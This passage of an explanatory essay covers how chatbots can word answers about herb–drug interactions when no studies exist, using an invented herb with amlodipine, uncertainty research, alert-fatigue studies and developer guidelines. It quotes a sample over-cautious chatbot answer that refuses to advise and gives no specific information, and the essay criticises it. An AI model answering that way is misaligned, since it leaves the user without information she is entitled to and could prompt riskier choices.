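People rarely saw either wording from models at the time. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty and warned that people would rely on wrong answers as a result.

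Admitting to gaps might make users trust a chatbot less, but the effect may be small. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Readers noticed when a figure was uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. The figures were on subjects such as unemployment and migration, where a range is easy to give, while an untested combination has no such range.

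Leaving out the quality of the evidence can also mislead people. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19* (Schneider et al., 2021) reports two randomized experiments in which 2,140 people in the United States saw a graphic about how well eye protection reduces the spread of the virus. Participants told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information about a quarter of a standard deviation less than those told nothing about its quality. Participants told that the evidence was high quality responded much like those told nothing.

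When nobody mentioned the quality of the evidence, people seemed to assume it was good. If they treat interactions the same way, someone who reads "no known interactions" with no further detail will respond as if good studies had found none.

### Whether doubt changes what people do

A general warning may lower people's trust in a chatbot without making them less confident in their decisions about whether to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using chatbots for health information. The messages reduced trust on every measure, but confidence in those decisions stayed fairly high in all five conditions, with no significant difference between people who saw a risk message and those who didn't.

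The messages may still have worked. People can be just as confident when they decide to ignore a chatbot as when they decide to follow it, so their behavior could change while their confidence stayed the same.

People also need to understand where a statement of doubt comes from. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants reviewed a model's answers to medical questions, sometimes with its uncertainty shown. Several complained that the uncertainty was hard to act on because they couldn't tell how the values were calculated. Some didn't check answers because they trusted the AI. Yet many checked often even without uncertainty information, possibly because the screen prominently displayed links and a search tool. Making an answer easy to check may help as much as warning people about it.

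The apixaban patients offer some evidence that people can reason well about limited data when they know it is limited. Several who understood that apixaban was a new medicine were more cautious and looked for information about interactions. Patients who knew that non-prescription products aren't held to the same rules as prescription drugs were also more likely to look for this information. These accounts come from interviews in 2017, so they can't show how common such reasoning is or whether the knowledge caused the caution.

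None of these experiments compared "no known interactions" with "nobody has studied this combination". Researchers could ask people to read the same question about an invented herb, answered with either "no known interactions", "nobody has studied this combination" or "a good study found no interaction". They would then ask how likely harm is, whether anyone has tested the combination, and whether the person would take the herb. Assadourian and colleagues calculated that they needed 388 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. On the same assumptions, comparing three answers would take about 1,200 people. If people responded to "no known interactions" much as they did to "a good study found no interaction", that would be direct evidence that the phrase gives false reassurance.

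## How should an answer be worded when there are no data?

Suppose a woman who takes amlodipine, a common medicine for high blood pressure, asks a chatbot whether she can drink fenwort tea for indigestion. Fenwort is an invented herb, and in this example nobody has tested it with amlodipine or checked whether it affects the enzymes that clear medicines from the body. The sample answers to her question are proposals that no one has tested on users.

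### Two bad answers

A misleading answer might read:

> Fenwort has no known interactions with amlodipine. It is a gentle herb that people have used for centuries to settle the stomach. You can talk to your doctor if you have any concerns.

All of this could be true, but the first sentence omits the fact that nobody has looked for an interaction. The centuries of use are almost irrelevant because amlodipine has been on sale only since about 1990. The answer advises her to see a doctor only if she has concerns, but the rest of it has already reassured her.

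An over-cautious answer might read:

> I can't advise on combining herbs with prescription medicines. Herbal products can cause serious and sometimes life-threatening interactions. Do not take fenwort, and consult your doctor before using any supplement.

This answer contains no information about fenwort or amlodipine. A chatbot could give it for any herb, so she can't tell whether fenwort is a proven danger like St John's wort or untested. If she has already drunk the tea, she might skip her amlodipine out of fear, which could be riskier than the tea.

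### A better answer, step by step

A better answer opens by saying what research the chatbot found. "I found no study of the two together" is more accurate than "nobody has studied them", because a search can miss a study. It is also clearer than "I'm not sure", which suggests that a better-informed chatbot would know.

The answer then gives the sources searched, the date of the search and the names used. It also states whether each source covers fenwort, so that she can judge how much weight to give a source that lists no interaction.

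The third step is to explain how each substance acts. Pharmacologists know nothing about fenwort, but they know enough about amlodipine to say what could go wrong. The liver breaks down amlodipine with CYP3A enzymes, so a herb that affects these enzymes could make the medicine's effect too strong or too weak.

The advice for this woman depends on what she would give up by following it. She loses little by leaving out the tea, because other indigestion remedies have a better record. She would lose much more by stopping amlodipine, so the AI should tell her not to.

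The symptoms to watch for should match the possible interaction. Too much amlodipine can cause dizziness, fainting and swollen ankles. Too little can usually be detected only with a blood pressure reading, because people rarely feel high blood pressure.

The answer should end by telling her whom to ask and what to ask them. *Evaluation of community pharmacists’ knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management*, a 2026 survey of 356 pharmacists, found that 48% mainly used websites such as Lexicomp and Micromedex to find interactions. A pharmacist who looks up fenwort there may find nothing, as the chatbot did. But any pharmacist can explain how much it would matter if her amlodipine level rose or fell, which doesn't require a study of fenwort.

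Put together, the answer might read:

> I found no study of fenwort taken with amlodipine, so I can't tell you that the combination is safe. On December 5, 2026, I searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and NatMed Pro, a supplement database, which has no entry for fenwort. Some herbs change how fast the liver breaks down amlodipine, which can make it too strong or too weak. I found no test of whether fenwort does this. Other indigestion remedies are better studied, so it makes sense to leave out the tea until you have asked a pharmacist. It's important to keep taking your amlodipine. If you have already drunk some of the tea, it's a good idea to check your blood pressure if you can, and to watch for dizziness or newly swollen ankles. If you faint, you need urgent help. It would help to show the pharmacist the packet and ask how much a rise or fall in your amlodipine level would matter.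 Do you take anything else? Are you pregnant, or do you have liver disease?

The answer is several times as long as the bad ones. This is a drawback because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. The answer therefore leaves out fenwort's history and traditional uses. A chatbot could shorten it further by giving only the first sentence and the advice, and offering the rest.

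### Short versions for five situations

With the facts about fenwort changed to suit each of the five situations behind "no known interaction", the short answers would differ:

| Situation | Short answer |
|---|---|
| Good studies found no interaction | "Researchers gave both to 20 volunteers, and amlodipine levels barely changed. An important change in level is therefore unlikely, but a study this small could miss a rare reaction." |
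| Many people take both, with no reports of harm | "I found no study of the two together. About a million people take both, and I found no reports of harm from the combination. That makes a common, serious harm less likely, but most harms go unreported." |
| No study, and no reason for concern | "I found no study of the two together. Laboratory tests showed that fenwort doesn't affect the enzyme that clears amlodipine, and it doesn't lower blood pressure, so a problem is unlikely." |
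| No study, but a reason for concern | "Don't combine these until you have spoken to a pharmacist. I found no study of the two together, but fenwort blocked the enzyme that clears amlodipine in laboratory tests, so your blood pressure could fall too low." |
| An interaction is on record, but the chatbot couldn't reach it | "I couldn't open the interaction database, so I haven't checked this combination. Ask a pharmacist before you drink the tea." |

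The fourth answer puts the advice first because the fourth situation is the only one with a specific reason to expect harm. In the fifth situation, a chatbot can report that its search failed, even though it can't report an interaction it missed. If it never searched, it should say that it is answering from memory.

### When there is a little evidence

A herb may have one or two weak studies instead of none. For such cases, the working group behind the GRADE scale has standard sentences, which Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, developed for summaries of medical research. The writer first rates the certainty of the evidence, then judges the size of the effect, and combines the two. Applied to fenwort, the sentences would be:

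| Certainty | Best estimate is an important rise | Best estimate is little or no change |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fenwort increases amlodipine levels. | Fenwort results in little to no difference in amlodipine levels. |
| Moderate | Fenwort probably increases amlodipine levels. | Fenwort probably results in little to no difference in amlodipine levels. |
| Low | Fenwort may increase amlodipine levels. | Fenwort may result in little to no difference in amlodipine levels. |
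| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of fenwort on amlodipine levels. | The same sentence. |

The column depends on the best estimate, not on whether the result is statistically significant. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that improves quality of life by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2, where a gain of 1 point matters. If certainty is low, they recommend writing that the treatment "may increase quality of life", although many writers would report "no effect" because the interval includes zero. Likewise, if a small, inconclusive study found that a herb raised a medicine's level by an important amount, the answer should say that the herb "may increase" the level, not that there is "no interaction".

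The team developed the wording through three workshops and a 2018 survey of 110 people. Of the 85 who answered the question, 84 agreed that a statement should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, but respondents agreed less about particular words. Between 35% and 40% rejected "does not reduce" for a result close to zero, while 20% rejected "little to no difference". Some objected that "may" could also mean "may not". For low certainty, 57% rejected "suggests". The team had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% rejected, but it kept "suggests" as an option.

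Respondents also warned that readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain" and preferred to say that the evidence is uncertain. The same wording would help in a chatbot's answer.

The survey can't show whether patients understand the sentences, because 72% of respondents were specialists in research methods and the questions were about whether the wording was acceptable. The scheme also has no sentence for a pair that nobody has studied, since GRADE rates only existing studies.

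### When "probably fine" is justified

Doctors and pharmacists often approve combinations that no one has tested, often with good reason. Pharmacologists may know what a product contains, how much of it reaches the blood and which enzymes it affects. If it doesn't affect any enzyme or transporter that the medicine depends on, and the two don't have similar effects on the body, an interaction is unlikely. "Probably fine" is then based on evidence, and a good answer includes the reason so that a pharmacist can check it.

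Familiarity alone is a much weaker reason. People had eaten grapefruit for generations before David Bailey and colleagues discovered that its juice can sharply raise the level of felodipine, a close relative of amlodipine. They found this by accident, in a study published in 1989, after using the juice to hide the taste of alcohol.

How sure one needs to be depends on what could go wrong. If *p* is the chance of a harmful interaction, *H* is how bad the harm would be and *B* is the benefit of the herb, taking it is worthwhile only if:

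*p* × *H* < *B*, or *p* < *B*/*H*

Suppose a harmful interaction with amlodipine would be 20 times as bad as the tea is beneficial. The tea is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 5%. If one in ten untested herbs interacts harmfully with amlodipine, she should skip the tea. If laboratory tests have lowered the estimated chance to 2%, she can reasonably drink it.

Now suppose she takes tacrolimus, which stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ. With too little she could lose the organ, and too much can damage her kidneys, so the harm might count as 500. The chance of an interaction would have to be below 0.2%, so 2% is ten times too high. The evidence about fenwort is equally good in both cases, but "probably fine" is reasonable advice only for amlodipine. Warfarin, digoxin and lithium also have a narrow margin between a helpful dose and a harmful one.

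Organ disease can make a small interaction larger. Suppose the kidneys and the liver each clear 50 units of a medicine an hour, and a herb halves the liver's share. Total clearance falls from 100 to 75, so the medicine's average level rises by a third (100/75). In someone whose damaged kidneys clear only 10 units, total clearance falls from 60 to 35, and the level rises by 71% (60/35). That person's level, already high before the herb, would now be almost three times that of a healthy person taking the medicine alone. A finding of no interaction in healthy volunteers therefore may not apply to a patient with kidney disease.

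A test of the medicine's level in the mother's blood doesn't show whether the herb harms the fetus. Pregnancy may also make the body clear some medicines faster or slower than usual. An answer of "probably fine" would need separate evidence about pregnancy, and that evidence is often missing even for well-known medicines.

### If every untested pair gets a warning

The strongest objection is that people will stop reading the warnings. Almost every combination of a herb and a medicine is untested, and most are probably harmless. If a chatbot warned about all of them, its users would ignore a few warnings, feel fine and conclude that the warnings meant nothing. If one of them then asked about St John's wort, the warning would matter but look like all the others. "No known interactions" may mislead a few people, but it keeps warnings rare enough for people to notice.

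Doctors' experience with interaction alerts seems to support the objection. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 80% of these alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

Prescribers often override an alert because it doesn't fit the patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* analyzed 38,409 alerts from a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. The software rated all of them "very severe", but prescribers overrode 88%. Half the alerts were about combining a newer type of blood-thinning tablet with injections of a type of heparin. Many false alarms arose because the software checked for overlapping medicines over too long a period, or ignored facts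 about the patient such as heart-rhythm measurements. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so the prescribers were usually right.

An override doesn't always mean that the doctor ignored the alert. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. In another 27%, the doctor said they would adjust the dose. These doctors may have taken the advice and still prescribed both drugs, although a busy doctor could also choose "will monitor" just to close the window.

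Habit probably plays a part too. The July 2026 review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospital nurses in which those who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. The nurses rated their own vigilance, so this is weak evidence that the alerts caused the difference. Timing matters as well, since staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) often dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart to do something else.

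Some overrides are dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates in a group of US primary care practices. Reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate. Of the other 158, 34 put patients at increased risk of serotonin syndrome. The share of appropriate overrides varies so much between studies that no single figure is reliable. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, reported a range of 0% to 95% for interaction alerts.

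It is also unclear how much patients gain when doctors do heed the alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The estimated reduction in the odds of harm was 14%, with a confidence interval from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. This result doesn't show that the alerts have no effect, because the data are compatible with both a large benefit and a moderate harm.

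### What the objection gets right

The research on alerts is a good reason not to warn about every untested pair. Suppose users ask about 100 untested pairs, of which ten interact. One chatbot warns about all 100, so 10% of its warnings are right. Another warns only when pharmacology gives a reason for concern, and eight of its 12 warnings are right. If users follow 20% of the first chatbot's warnings, it protects two of the ten users at risk. If they follow 60% of the second's, it protects about five. The second chatbot misses two interactions, but it protects more people as long as users follow its warnings more than 1.25 times as often (10/8).

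Some evidence suggests that prescribers pay more attention to alerts when they are selective. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. In the US primary care practices, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts, prescribers accepted 40%, about twice the average implied by O'Sullivan and colleagues' estimate. Other differences between the hospitals and practices could explain that gap, and the July 2026 review notes that the proposed remedies have proved feasible only at single sites.

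But the objection doesn't justify "no known interactions", because an answer can report a lack of data without giving a warning. From "I found no study of the two together, but a problem is unlikely", users learn about the gap and can still go ahead. The comparison with alerts is also imperfect, because an alert interrupts a doctor who is doing something else, while a chatbot's user has asked about the combination.

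If most answers about herbs begin with "I found no study", users may still learn to skip that sentence, as many supplement buyers overlook the FDA disclaimer. Keeping the sentence short and following it with something specific to the herb might help. So might saving "don't combine these" for pairs with a reason for concern and for people who would be badly hurt by a mistake. Researchers could test this by giving people a series of answers about different herbs and checking whether they still notice the one that contains a real warning.

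### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, recommends as a rule of thumb that a model express uncertainty whenever this would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. This clearly applies to a question about an untested herb. The *Model Spec* also recommends ordinary language over percentages by default, which suits this case because any percentage would be mostly a guess.

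OpenAI also ranks possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. If fenwort later turns out to be harmless, "it's safe" would count as a confident right answer, even though the model had no evidence for it. The ranking works better if the model is answering a question about evidence, because "I found no study of the two together" can be both confident and right.

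The suggested phrases are similarly limited, because "I'm not sure", "I think" and "it might be" describe the model's own doubt rather than a gap in research. OpenAI lists "inherent world limitations" as a separate source of uncertainty, but its examples are subjective experiences, private information and historical what-ifs. A missing study would also fit this category, and including one as an example would make the guidance clearer.

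The *Model Spec* also tells models not to mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". "No known interactions" can have that effect if the model deliberately leaves out that nobody has looked for any. The highest court in Massachusetts applied a similar principle to pharmacies in *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), holding that a pharmacy that chooses to give patients drug information must make it complete and accurate. The short list of warnings CVS had given a patient for the antidepressant trazodone omitted a significant side effect.

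OpenAI has updated the document since the October 2025 version described here. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 update clarified how models should handle unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The same notes show that developers are also trying to reduce hedging, since in March 2026 OpenAI listed fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements in GPT-5.3 Instant. Training against caveats could remove the over-cautious answer about fenwort, but it could also remove the sentence about missing studies unless the human or model graders can tell the two apart.

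When Anthropic announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said more generally that Claude should meet "high standards of honesty", speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. This favors telling the woman what is missing and letting her decide, rather than falsely reassuring her or refusing outright. In the announcement, Anthropic leaves detailed instructions on subjects such as medical advice to separate guidelines.

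Both companies' documents describe intended behavior, and Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may not always match it. Neither document is evidence of how a model will answer a question about a herb.

### What software can do beyond wording

A well-worded answer is only as good as the search behind it. Some references, such as the Liverpool checker for HIV medicines, already mark pairs with no clear data. A system should consult these where they exist and pass the mark on to the user. For each source, it could record one of five results:

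- The source describes a study of the pair.
- The source states that there are no data on the pair.
- The source covers the herb but doesn't mention the medicine.
- The source doesn't cover the herb.
- The search failed, or the system couldn't match the herb's name.

The software could then prevent the model from writing "no known interactions" unless it also states which of these results it got. This matters because a model's reasoning may mention a gap that its answer omits. A fixed record of the search would let a second program check the answer against it. The system should also keep conflicting results separate. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, a comparison of three databases from May 2026, found that they disagreed more about how to manage an interaction than about its severity or the evidence for it. A single summary could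 hide that one database advised patients to avoid a pair of drugs and another advised no action.

Researchers have tested parts of this design. Min and colleagues found that models were much better at judging incomplete records when the records included a written description of their coverage. AboutHerbsAI, the system built on a cancer center's herb database, gave more correct answers than general chatbots, but only about well-studied supplements. Hou and colleagues warn that vague or everyday words, such as "hangover", may cause it problems. If the system can't match a user's word to an entry, it should report that it didn't recognize the word, not that it found no interaction.

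On November 24, 2026, OpenAI introduced healthcare versions of its models that can search an index of medical evidence and cite what they find, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Citations should make it easier to check a claim that a study exists, but they help less with an untested herb, because there is no study to cite. For such an herb, the system would need to show what it searched and that it found nothing.

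The *Model Spec* gives a good example of how to report a failure. A user uploads a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the medicine's name. Guessing that it is ibuprofen counts as a violation. A model should be equally honest when a database search fails.

Developers could easily test this by disconnecting the interaction database, asking about a pair with a well-documented interaction, such as Paxlovid and verapamil, and seeing whether the chatbot reports that it couldn't check. Then they could reconnect the database and ask about an invented herb, which should produce a different answer.
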